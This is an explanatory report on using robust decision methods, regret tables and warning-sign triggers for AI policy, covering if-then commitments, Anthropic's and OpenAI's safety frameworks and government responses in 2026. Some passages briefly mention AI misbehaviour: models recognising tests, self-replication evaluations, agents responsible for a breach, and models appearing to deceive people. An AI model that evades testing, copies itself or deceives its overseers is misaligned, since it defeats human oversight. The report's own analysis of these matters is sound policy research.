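The last step matters because officials usually have conflicting goals. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method as a way to analyse many scenarios and objectives together. A computer can show that one policy saves more money and another saves more lives, but someone still has to decide how to weigh money against lives.

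### Planning California's water supply

RAND says its staff use the method in areas including water planning, energy and coastal resilience. One of the clearest examples is David Groves and Lempert's 2007 study of water supply on California's south coast, which Helgeson (2018) explains in detail in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*. The study was simplified and covered uncertainty about how much water towns and cities would need, but not about the climate.

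Groves and Lempert compared 24 strategies, each a different mix of new supply projects and efficiency improvements. They began with the strategy that looked best under the state water department's demand projections. Their model had 16 uncertain factors, and they simulated 2000 to 2030 in 500 futures. They counted the starting strategy as a failure in any future where another strategy was cheaper by more than a set amount.

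Most of the failures fell into two groups. In "Soft Landing", the state built more supply than it needed, and in "Rapid Growth" it built too little. Groves and Lempert could describe both groups with only three of the 16 factors: population growth, the cost of efficiency measures, and how much water people would save without any new programme.

This gave planners a much shorter, though rough, list of things to worry about. The two groups contained 75% of the failures, and the rest were scattered elsewhere. The starting strategy failed in 63% of the futures in one group and 61% in the other, so for every 75 failures, the groups also contained about 45 futures in which the strategy did well. Groves and Lempert could have captured more of the failures with a longer description, but officials would have found it harder to use.

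### Regret in a worked example

In the California study, a strategy's success depended on how it compared with the alternatives. Analysts call the gap regret, which is the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any available policy would have had there. When the results are costs,

regret = cost of the policy − lowest cost of any available policy in the same future

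Suppose a government is comparing three AI policies. It can wait and pass no new rules. It can adapt, by starting with modest rules and preparing to tighten them. Or it can impose strict rules now. The costs below are invented, in billions of pounds, and include both the burden of the rules and the harm from AI:

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Accelerated progress |
|---|---|---|---|
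| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Adapt | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Strict rules now | 30 | 30 | 35 |

The lowest costs in the three futures are 0, 20 and 35. If the government waits and progress accelerates, its regret is 100 − 35, or 65. The full set is:

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Accelerated progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 65 | 65 |
| Adapt | 10 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
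| Strict rules now | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Adapting has the smallest maximum regret. It is the cheapest policy in only one of the three futures, but in the other two it costs at most £15 billion more than the cheapest. Decision theorists call this way of choosing minimax regret. An official who looked only at the worst possible cost would choose strict rules instead, because they cost at most £35 billion, while adapting could cost £50 billion.

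People who use Robust Decision Making don't have to follow the minimax regret rule, and often look for a policy with small regret in a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, found no guidance from the method's developers on how small is small enough, and the threshold can change how policies compare. If officials accept a regret of up to £20 billion, adapting passes in all three futures and the other policies pass in two. If they accept only £10 billion, adapting and strict rules tie, passing in two futures each.

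### What the odds would have to be

An official who is willing to estimate probabilities can compare expected costs instead. Suppose one adviser thinks slow progress is 80% likely, continued progress 15% and acceleration 5%. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 100, or £11 billion. A second adviser puts the probabilities at 20%, 20% and 60%:

| Probabilities of slow, continued and accelerated progress | Wait | Adapt | Strict rules now |
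|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 11 | 13.5 | 30.25 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 68 | 36 | 33 |

The first adviser would wait and the second would impose strict rules. Neither would choose to adapt, although it has the smallest maximum regret.

The policy that is best on one estimate can be terrible on another that fits the evidence equally well. Adapting costs £2.5 billion more than waiting if the first adviser is right, but £32 billion less if the second is. A government that can't tell which adviser to believe could reasonably treat the £2.5 billion as the price of insurance. Some philosophers would instead tell the government to act on its best estimate. John Broome recommends this for climate policy, even where the evidence doesn't point to a single set of probabilities.

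The government can also work out how likely acceleration would have to be to change its choice. If slow and continued progress are equally likely, adapting has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of acceleration is below 50%. Officials who put that chance at 10% and 40% therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement to make this decision.

David Robalino and Lempert did something similar in a 2000 study of carbon taxes and subsidies for cleaner technology. They used 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a much larger number of possible futures. They then mapped whether a tax alone or a tax with a subsidy would be better, depending on the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy would break standard assumptions about how people learn about new technology and how its costs fall. The tax with a subsidy was better if both probabilities were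 moderate or high.

Workman (2021) gives another reason to avoid models that calculate a single best climate policy: the people affected have very different values. The same applies to AI. If one minister cares most about jobs and another about security, they may not even agree on the costs in the first table.

### An option nobody wants can change the answer

Suppose someone now adds an emergency ban on advanced AI, which would cost 90, 90 and 5 in the three futures. No minister would choose it, because in two of the futures it costs more than twice as much as any other policy. But it reduces the lowest possible cost under accelerated progress from 35 to 5, and this changes the other policies' regrets:

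| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Accelerated progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 95 | 95 |
| Adapt | 10 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Strict rules now | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Emergency ban | 90 | 70 | 0 | 90 |

Minimax regret now favours strict rules, although the costs of adapting and of strict rules have not changed. Someone who wanted strict rules could get them by proposing a ban.

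Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which a candidate with no chance of winning changes who wins, and they think it is a strong reason not to use regret. Lempert and his colleagues had defended regret by arguing that leaders want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight beside the available alternatives. That is realistic about politics, since critics would certainly point out, if progress did accelerate, that a ban would have cost only £5 billion. But fear of criticism is a poor reason for a government to choose a different policy.

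Analysts can reduce the problem by leaving out options that a government could not carry out, and by running the comparison with and without options that may not be feasible. If including those options changes the result, officials should know before they choose.

### Does robustness rely on hidden probabilities?

Analysts who choose the policy that succeeds in the most simulated futures, say 450 of 500, make the same choice as if they had treated all 500 futures as equally likely and picked the policy with the highest chance of success, in this case 90%. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether analysts who report such counts are still using probabilities without stating them.

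The share of futures in which a policy fails depends on how analysts spread out those futures. Suppose they think the length of tasks AI can complete will double every 3 to 12 months. If they spread the doubling times evenly over that range, a third of their futures have a doubling time under six months. But they could also describe the same range as one to four doublings a year. If they spread those rates evenly, two thirds of their futures have a doubling time under six months. A policy that fails when the doubling time is under six months would look twice as likely to fail in the second analysis, even though both analyses use the same evidence about AI.

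Mogensen and Thorstad suggest, as a possible reply, that analysts could test each policy against many sets of probabilities instead of many futures, and choose the policy that does acceptably well on most of them. If the evidence is too poor for any of these sets to be the correct one, counting them does not implicitly assign a probability that one of them is correct.

They are not sure this works. People who write about deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. An official who believed this and gave equal weight to a 10% and a 50% chance of acceleration would in effect be assuming a 30% chance. The reply also doesn't help with the more common practice of counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

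The minimax regret rule avoids this objection because it doesn't involve counting futures. But its result depends heavily on which futures are on the list. Suppose analysts add a fourth future to the original table, in which AI gets out of control and the three policies cost 300, 200 and 100. The largest regret from adapting rises from 15 to 100, and strict rules become the preferred policy. Officials have to judge roughly how likely that future is to decide whether it is plausible enough to include.

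Robust methods therefore reduce the need for probabilities but don't remove it. They are still useful, because experts who can't agree whether the chance of a disaster is 2% or 40% may well agree that a plan should account for it.

### Why settle for "good enough"?

Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a target instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon used the word for people who look at options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough, as many house buyers do. Stopping saves them time, and further searching might not turn up anything better. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that these reasons can't justify satisficing in a final choice between policies, because by then officials can see all the options side by side.

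If we choose the policy that is best on the largest number of probability estimates, the result can depend on how many versions of each policy we consider. Mogensen and Thorstad show this by treating each estimate as a voter. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. The combined policy wins. But if it has two versions, one with a more generous subsidy, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax alone wins with 40%.

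If voters can instead approve of every policy they find acceptable, most supporters of one combined policy will also approve of the other, so the split does no harm. A satisficing rule works like this kind of vote. This matters for governments because officials can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

For this to work, "acceptable" has to mean meeting a fixed standard, such as a maximum cost. If it means having small regret, adding an option can still change the result, as the emergency ban did. A fixed standard also deals better with catastrophe. If AI would cause an equally bad disaster under every policy, each policy would have zero regret in that future. Every policy would fail a fixed standard, so officials would at least know to look for a new one.

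But officials then have to choose the standard. This is how many of the three original futures each policy gets through:

| Highest acceptable cost | Wait | Adapt | Strict rules now |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 billion | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| £40 billion | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| £50 billion | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Adapting is the better policy if the standard is £20 billion, strict rules are better if it is £40 billion, and the two tie at £50 billion. A fixed standard therefore makes most sense where there is a natural limit, such as the number of patients a health service can treat. Where there is no such limit, officials should compare the policies under several standards. Mogensen and Thorstad also accept that the comparison with voting is inconclusive, because other voting methods that need no standard of acceptability may be better still.

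### Who decides what goes in the table?

All of these rules start from a finished table of policies, futures and results. Helgeson argues that as uncertainty deepens, more of the difficulty lies in making the table. He thinks decision theorists have given little advice about this, and that people who developed methods like Robust Decision Making have done more.

Their methods can introduce a bias, however. Groves and Lempert divided the futures according to where the state's preferred strategy failed. Another strategy might fail in different conditions, such as when construction costs rise, and officials who saw only the "Soft Landing" and "Rapid Growth" scenarios would not notice. Defenders reply that analysts can repeat the process with each strategy as the starting point, so officials see the problem from several sides. Helgeson notes that this fits badly with decision theorists' usual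 view that people should settle on one description of a problem before choosing. The reply is still a good one if analysts show officials every version, not only the one that supports the policy the analysts favour.

Small choices about what to measure can also matter. Researchers studying four connected reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin looked for operating rules that balanced hydropower, water for farms and flood protection for Hanoi. In one version of the problem, they judged each set of rules by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulations. Slightly different versions produced significantly different shortlists of rules.

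Analysts of an AI policy would face the same kind of choice in deciding whether to count lost jobs as a cost or leave them for other policies to address. Officials could easily miss that choice, because each cell would show only a single number.

### Do people make better decisions this way?

Lempert and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that the method would have to be tested to see whether it improves decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad found little evidence for or against it in long-term policy, because it is recent and its long-run results are not yet visible. Existing studies look at how decision-makers use and view the tools. In 2019 Lempert still listed more extensive evaluation as future work.

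Mogensen and Thorstad accept that defenders may have plenty of evidence that forecasting fails under deep uncertainty, but that evidence doesn't show that this particular alternative works better than others.

AI policy might provide some evidence about this method sooner than climate policy would, because many of the futures that worry officials would arrive by 2030. But only one future will happen, so nobody could check how the chosen policy would have done in the others. A fairer test would compare many decisions, some made with the method and some without.

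### What people have proposed for AI

The method has so far had little influence on AI policy. The most recent general case for it is Lempert's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), which concerns the rapid growth of human activity and its effects on the planet. He wants experts to use several models instead of one, keep learning, and work out robust solutions with decision-makers and the public. RAND's summary of the paper does not mention AI, but the argument applies to a technology that keeps surprising experts.

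Since 2022, a few people interested in AI risk have posted proposals on online forums for exploratory modelling of AI policy. In exploratory modelling, researchers run a model many times with different assumptions to see what could happen, without treating any run as a forecast. One proposal is to simulate governments, companies, campaign groups and users as separate agents, each with its own goals and rules of behaviour. A program would find the futures with the worst outcomes, search for policies that do well in them, and test those policies in thousands of other futures.

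The proposal includes two sketches that its author describes as very rough, one about making AI fair to different groups and one about the risk of human extinction. Another post, from 2026, says its author had seen many probability forecasts about AI but no computer-based exploratory modelling.

No government appears to have published a full analysis of this kind for AI. The nearest equivalents are the scenario sets from the UK and the OECD, but neither includes a model for calculating a policy's effects.

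### What an AI model would need

Water planners start with much better models. In an example based on Boston's reservoirs, researchers linked yearly rainfall and temperature to the chance that the system would meet all demand in a given year. They set a target of 95% and worked backwards to find every combination of rainfall and temperature at which the system would miss it. They needed to ask climate scientists how likely those conditions were only after this step.

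To do the same for AI, analysts would need several things that they mostly lack:

- **A link from conditions to harm.** Physics and decades of measurements tell engineers how rain becomes stored water. No equation turns the ability of AI models and the number of people using them into a number of serious incidents.
- **The effects of each policy.** Engineers can calculate how much water a new reservoir will hold. The UN panel on AI found that people rarely measure what AI rules achieve.
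- **Past data to check the model against.** A flood model that can't reproduce past floods is probably wrong. Records of AI incidents are short and incomplete, and many of them involve systems that no longer resemble the current ones.
- **Believable limits for the uncertain factors.** The OECD's lower scenarios for 2030 were out of date within months, so analysts would have to set wide ranges and revise them often.
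- **A way to represent people's reactions.** A river does not change course to avoid a regulation, but a company may move its work abroad or run fewer tests.

Simulating each company as an agent would help with the last of these, but analysts would have to guess the rules the agents follow. A model with hundreds of guessed rules could produce thousands of futures that are all wrong in the same way. In *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, a chapter written for DARPA, Popper (2022) warns that extra detail can also make a model harder to question, because fewer people understand it and even its builders may lose sight of their starting assumptions.

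Governments could start with narrower problems, where a simple model is enough. Suppose hospitals take 30 days to fix a newly announced software flaw, and attackers using AI take between 1 and 60 days to learn to exploit it. The number of days a hospital is exposed is

days exposed = days to fix − days to exploit

or zero if the fix comes first. If the health service can tolerate 7 days, its current arrangements fail whenever attackers need less than 23 days. Cutting the time to fix a flaw to 14 days would protect hospitals unless attackers need less than 7. Officials could then compare the cost of faster repairs with the extra futures they cover, and watch how quickly attackers are working. These figures are invented, but a health service could measure the real ones.

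Even a good model would face obstacles inside a government. Popper describes several in national security that would also apply to AI. Junior staff often know how uncertain a finding is, but that knowledge is lost as they summarise the finding for their superiors. The US defence department writes scenarios for its planners, but agreeing on them takes so much negotiation that nobody wants to reopen them, even when conditions change. People can also win an argument by adding model runs that support their side until others give up. Popper observes that governments often set up, with great publicity, teams to think about the future and then neglect them. The teams that last are those whose work other departments have started to ask for.

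## Tying government action to warning signs

In the last section's worked example, the policy with the smallest maximum regret was to start with modest rules and prepare to tighten them. That policy works only if officials notice in time that the rules need tightening. They can improve their chances by setting triggers, which are observations chosen in advance to prompt a planned action.

A trigger for AI policy needs to go off while governments still have time to act, just as a car's fuel light comes on while there is still enough fuel to reach a petrol station.

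### The parts of an adaptive plan

An adaptive plan combines actions to take now with actions to take later if conditions change. For each later action, officials have to settle five things. The invented health service from the last section, which takes 30 days to fix a newly announced software flaw and can tolerate 7 days of exposure, might settle them like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
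| What officials watch | How many days attackers using AI take to exploit a new flaw |
| Trigger | The typical time falls below a set number of days |
| Prepared action | Hire staff and change contracts so that hospitals fix flaws within 14 days |
| Who decides | The health service's head of security, with money already approved |
| Review date | Every six months, and after any serious attack |

If nobody has approved the money, the trigger will start a budget argument instead of the repairs. Without a review date, officials may keep watching a sign that is no longer informative, such as a benchmark that every new model passes.

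### Planning in pathways

Dutch water planners helped develop a fuller version of this called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners first work out the conditions under which a policy would stop meeting its goal, such as the sea level at which a flood barrier would no longer protect a city. They then map the actions that could follow, including which choices would rule out others later. They use scenarios only after that, to estimate when they will have to choose.

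This order suits AI because forecasts of AI progress change so often. If a plan is for "when AI can do a month of software work", a new forecast changes only when it is expected to take effect, whereas a plan for "2028" may have to be rewritten.

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) explains how to choose which signs to monitor. A good sign is measurable, gives enough warning and rarely raises a false alarm or misses a real change. It also has to convince the people who must act and fit how their organisation makes decisions. Few signs do well on all these criteria. For example, global sea level gives an earlier signal than sea level on the Dutch coast, but flood damage is more convincing.

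AI policymakers face a similar choice:

| Sign | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Developers can measure it before release | It is a rough guide to danger |
| Test results | They can reveal an ability before anyone misuses it | The test may be faulty, or the model may recognise it |
| Serious incidents | They are hard to dismiss | They come late, and people may not report them |

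Haasnoot and colleagues recommend a mixture of signs for this reason. They also recommend monitoring the assumptions behind a plan. For example, a rule that covers only a few large companies depends on the assumption that nobody else can offer an equally dangerous model, so officials should track how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

### What London's flood plan shows about deadlines

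The Thames Barrier protects London from high tides and storm surges, and it has to close more often as the sea rises. Climate London's *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) lists an average of 50 closures a year among the limits in the city's flood plan. Engineers must finish the next improvements before closures reach that limit, so planners have to start years earlier.

The Environment Agency manages flood risk in England. Its *Taking an adaptive approach* describes how it monitors signs such as sea level and the condition of flood defences. The agency reviews these signs every five years and updates its plan every ten.

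The first full update, described in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the deadline for deciding how to replace or upgrade the barrier from 2050 to 2040. The chosen option has to be working by 2070, so deciding by 2040 leaves 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20.

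The agency had also allowed 5 years to plan the upgrades downstream of the barrier, and now allows 10 to 15. If experienced flood engineers can underestimate a planning period by half or more, AI policymakers should expect to make mistakes at least as large.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because sea level changes slowly enough that the agency can review its plan every five years without missing much. An AI capability that doubled every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold between reviews.

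### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has a certain capability, its developer will delay the model until certain protections are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a model that can advise an attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The attacker might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer must reliably prevent even determined users from getting this advice from the model, and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model. A developer that can't ensure both should not deploy the model, or even store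 it.

People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on this kind of promise. Someone who expects it next year thinks the protections will come soon, while someone who expects it never to arrive thinks the developer has agreed to little more than running some tests.

Testing the "if" directly would involve making a weapon, so testers start with an easier test, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on it probably lacks the dangerous capability, provided the testers have brought out the model's full ability. A good score doesn't show that the model has the capability, so the developer then needs a harder test. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when the tests show that a capability is near, before it is clearly present.

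He accepts that these promises suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. For example, it would be hard to set a trigger for chatbots' effect on teenagers' mental health, because the harm may not begin at any single point.

Karnofsky thought in 2024 that the practices might be mature enough for formal standards in about two years, and that governments could then turn them into rules. That has only partly happened. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but the companies still choose their own thresholds.

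### How early a trigger has to be

If a capability doubles every d months and the response takes T months, then

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−T/d)

Suppose the response takes a year and officials think the danger begins when AI can complete software tasks that take a person 160 hours. That figure is invented, but the doubling times are the ones that forecasters use:

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Trigger as a share of the dangerous level | Trigger in this example |
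|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1 | About 1/17 | 9 hours |
| Four months | 3 | 1/8 | 20 hours |
| Seven months | 1.7 | About 1/3 | 49 hours |

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. With an 89-day doubling time, officials should already have started by then. With a seven-month doubling time, they had about 14 months before they needed to start. They would have to choose a trigger without knowing which rate would continue, and assuming the fast one is safer if starting early has little downside.

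Officials also could not be sure when a model had reached the 20-hour trigger, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. They would need either a better test or a lower trigger.

The response time also has to include every delay between when a model gains the capability and when the protection works. If it takes four months to test the model, report the result and make a decision, the response takes 16 months instead of 12. If the capability doubles every four months, the trigger falls from 1/8 of the dangerous level to 1/16.

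For a measure that falls as danger grows, officials multiply the failure threshold instead of dividing it. The health service's current arrangements fail when attackers need less than 23 days to exploit a flaw. If that time halves every six months and faster repairs take a year to arrange, the trigger is 23 × 4, or 92 days. The health service thinks attackers need between 1 and 60 days. That whole range is below the trigger, so it should start arranging faster repairs now, without waiting for a better estimate.

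Pass rates need different treatment because they cannot keep doubling. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success on its tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The odds of success therefore rose about 28-fold, from 1:19 to 3:2. If the odds grew by the same factor in each of the two years, the pass rate was about 22% after the first. A government that needed a year to prepare for a 60% pass rate should have started then.

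### Measurement error and false alarms

Even if a trigger is well chosen, a noisy test can fail to show when a model reaches it. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of about 3.5 doublings. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so one standard error is roughly 0.9 of a doubling.

When a model reaches exactly 1/8 of the dangerous level, a test this noisy is about as likely to put it below the trigger as above. To cut the chance of a miss from 50% to 5%, officials have to lower the trigger by 1.645 standard errors, or about 1.5 doublings, to 2^(−4.5), or about 1/23, of the dangerous level. At four months a doubling, they would start about six months earlier on average than with a perfect test.

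A lower trigger causes more false alarms. Suppose testers examine 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous. Their test catches a dangerous model 95% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. On average it produces 0.95 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones a year, so two thirds of the alarms are false. If each alarm delays a release and each delay costs £40 million, the total is £114 million a year on average.

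A second test can reduce that cost. If it costs £1 million, clears 90% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 10% of the dangerous models, the annual cost falls by £69 million to about £45 million, but the chance of missing the dangerous model rises from 5% to 14.5%. The second test is therefore worth using only if a miss would cost less than about £730 million. For a possible pandemic, officials should accept the false alarms, or keep temporary protections in place while they run the second test.

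Haasnoot and colleagues similarly distinguish weak signals, which may justify more research, from strong ones, which justify action. The Dutch programme followed this approach when it saw early signs that sea level might rise faster than its scenarios assumed. It commissioned more research but did not change its construction schedule.

False alarms also affect ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. If this happens often, customers will press the company to relax the safeguards.

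### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy set required protections for each level of model capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before its models reached the next level.

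Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that unconditional promise. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) also said it had learned about the old policy's shortcomings and wanted to be more open about its decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers regular risk reports and outside review of them, and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

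Outsiders may learn more about Anthropic's risks under the new policy than under the old one, but a risk report only describes a danger and doesn't require the company to stop, as its old promise would have. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless.

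The second conclusion goes too far, because a company can keep a promise for years before dropping it, and this promise led Anthropic to prepare. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic said several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next level's protections in time. Still, a government should not rely on a promise that a company can withdraw by publishing a new document.

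Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would probably not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a competitor that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause is more honest than a promise the company won't keep. However, if every company has one, a single competitor that refuses to take part can release all the others from their commitments.

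### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI kept its threshold and announced when a model crossed it. Its Preparedness Framework rates how dangerous a model's abilities are, and in cybersecurity the two most serious levels are High and Critical:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Launched the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
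| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a Critical model is one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), was a sensible use of an early trigger because the company acted when it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. It slowed Astra's release and paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra as two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. These reasons were separate, since Astra took no part in the breach (Tarre,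 *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, 2026).

The consequences of reaching the top level, Critical, have changed. Under OpenAI's framework as Karnofsky described it in 2024, the company could continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was High or lower, and could deploy it only if that risk was Medium or lower. By September 2026, a Critical rating meant stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra both its first Critical model and the most capable model it has broadly deployed.

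OpenAI might still have met the old rule, which applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, if Astra's safeguards were strong enough. But a reader who remembered only that "Critical" once meant "stop" would have misunderstood the announcement. Anyone checking a threshold needs to know both where it is set and what happens when a model crosses it.

OpenAI also defines the levels, runs the tests, interprets the results and sells the model. Anyone not already testing Astra had two days to object between the classification and the start of the release.

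The most useful figure for governments may be the time between the two levels, about seven months. A government that started a year-long programme to protect hospitals when OpenAI reached High would still have had five months of work left when Astra reached Critical.

### How governments responded in 2026

To learn whether warning signs lead to action, it helps to separate responses that cite the evidence from those that only came after it.

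The United Nations panel's brief of 21 September clearly belongs in the first group because it was about the breach. It appeared 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But the panel only advises governments, so its brief gave them more evidence to act on.

The White House accord came eight days later. Officials may have had the breach in mind, but the timing alone does not show this. OpenAI had also classified Astra as Critical in between, and either event, or something else, could have prompted the accord.

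In the UK, AISI published results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and May, and the government published its revised AI scenarios on 15 June. AISI helped to write the scenarios, but GO-Science labels them "not a statement of policy", and they don't commit any department to any action.

A government can respond to a warning sign only after learning of it, which can take months. In a 2026 incident involving the online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access took place on 18 June and the government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. If AI capabilities doubled every four months, they would have grown by about 60% in that time. A government that planned to act within a month of an incident would have missed its deadline by almost two months by the time it received such a report.

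None of these responses seems to have followed from a trigger a government had set in advance. The clearest triggers already in law are thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, such as the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU imposes stricter duties on its developer. These thresholds apply automatically, before any harm occurs. But an event like the Hugging Face breach can't trigger them, because they don't depend on what the model does.

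### Who should watch

Someone has to watch the warning signs full time, because officials with other duties will tend to look only after something goes wrong. The Dutch water programme gave this job to a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water and the economy. They look for outside changes that might require a new decision, while a separate team checks whether the existing plan is working. Some people in the programme doubted the group was needed, since they already had scenarios and a review every six years.

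In April 2026, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the UK's Alan Turing Institute, proposed something similar for AI. Horton's *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (2026) reports that the centre wants a standing group from several disciplines to assess AI for national security. It also wants secure places to test advanced systems and secure channels for sharing information with frontier developers.

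CETaS is particularly concerned about changes in how AI works. It identifies 15 emerging approaches, including new model designs and kinds of hardware, and expects future advances to come from combining them. Existing benchmarks could miss such a change, and thresholds based on computing power would miss a new method that needed much less of it. A group that only followed past trends would probably notice the change too late.

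AISI already does part of this job by testing frontier models and publishing trends. Its report on self-replication shows why people need to interpret the results. Models had become much better at the tests, but AISI had found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. A trigger based on ability would prompt a response much sooner than one based on behaviour. The ability trigger is safer for a danger that might appear suddenly, but it will produce more false alarms.

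A new group would add little by duplicating AISI's tests. It would be more useful if it combined AISI's results with intelligence, incident reports and economic data, and told a named minister when a trigger had been reached. The minister should then have to act or publish a reason for not acting. Otherwise, the group could become another source of unused reports.

### A shared register of plans

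A government also needs to know what companies and other agencies will do. When Hugging Face disclosed its breach, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. In a faster attack, a cloud provider might shut down computers that investigators need, or two agencies might give hospitals conflicting advice.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing failures and include too little on how organisations would respond together. It proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority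 would compare the plans, look for gaps and hold regular exercises.

Other fields have parts of such a system. International health rules require countries to report certain threats within a fixed time, and the nuclear industry has a standard scale for describing accidents. AI incidents are harder to sort into categories, because a cyberattack on a laboratory might also become a biological danger.

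Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which people stopped contributing enough to prevent a disaster when they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay. Companies that can see one another's plans have less reason to fear being the only one to slow down. They would still have reasons to hide information from competitors, so he would limit who could read each plan.

Mengesha acknowledges that companies might fill the registry with impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out, and that officials might mistake a full set of plans for readiness. One of his remedies is a bond, a sum of money that a company loses if it does not act when its trigger is met. The bond would have to be large. If acting means a delay that costs the company £500 million, and there is an 80% chance that the authority would enforce the penalty, the bond must exceed £625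 million for acting to be cheaper on average.

### What if triggers get moved when they matter?

Critics of triggers can point out that as competition increased, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A trigger is hardest to obey when it is about to be met, which is also when the people who must obey it have the most reason to find fault with it.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint. It imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. The post argues that models have since done these things or come close, so companies should pause now. This argument has some force, because people do get used to events that would once have alarmed them. But anyone who writes a 2020 trigger today already knows what has happened since, and "looks like deception" is too vague to settle whether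 the trigger has been met. The example therefore supports writing precise triggers early more than it supports pausing now.

Governments can have good reasons to move a trigger. The Environment Agency moved two of its deadlines because it had better evidence, and both changes made the plan stricter. If officials could never revise a trigger, they might have to act on one based on a faulty benchmark.

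A government can make bad revisions to its triggers harder without forbidding good ones. It could let officials tighten a trigger at any time but loosen it only at a scheduled review, with published reasons and the agreement of someone who does not bear the cost of complying with it. A looser trigger could apply only to future models, so that nobody could loosen a trigger for a model that was about to set it off. These rules are suggestions, and if they were adopted, a determined legislature could repeal them.

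Legal force would also help with competition. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that does not, but a rule that covers every company selling in a large market removes much of that disadvantage. California's law does not yet work this way, because developers can still rewrite the frameworks they have to follow.

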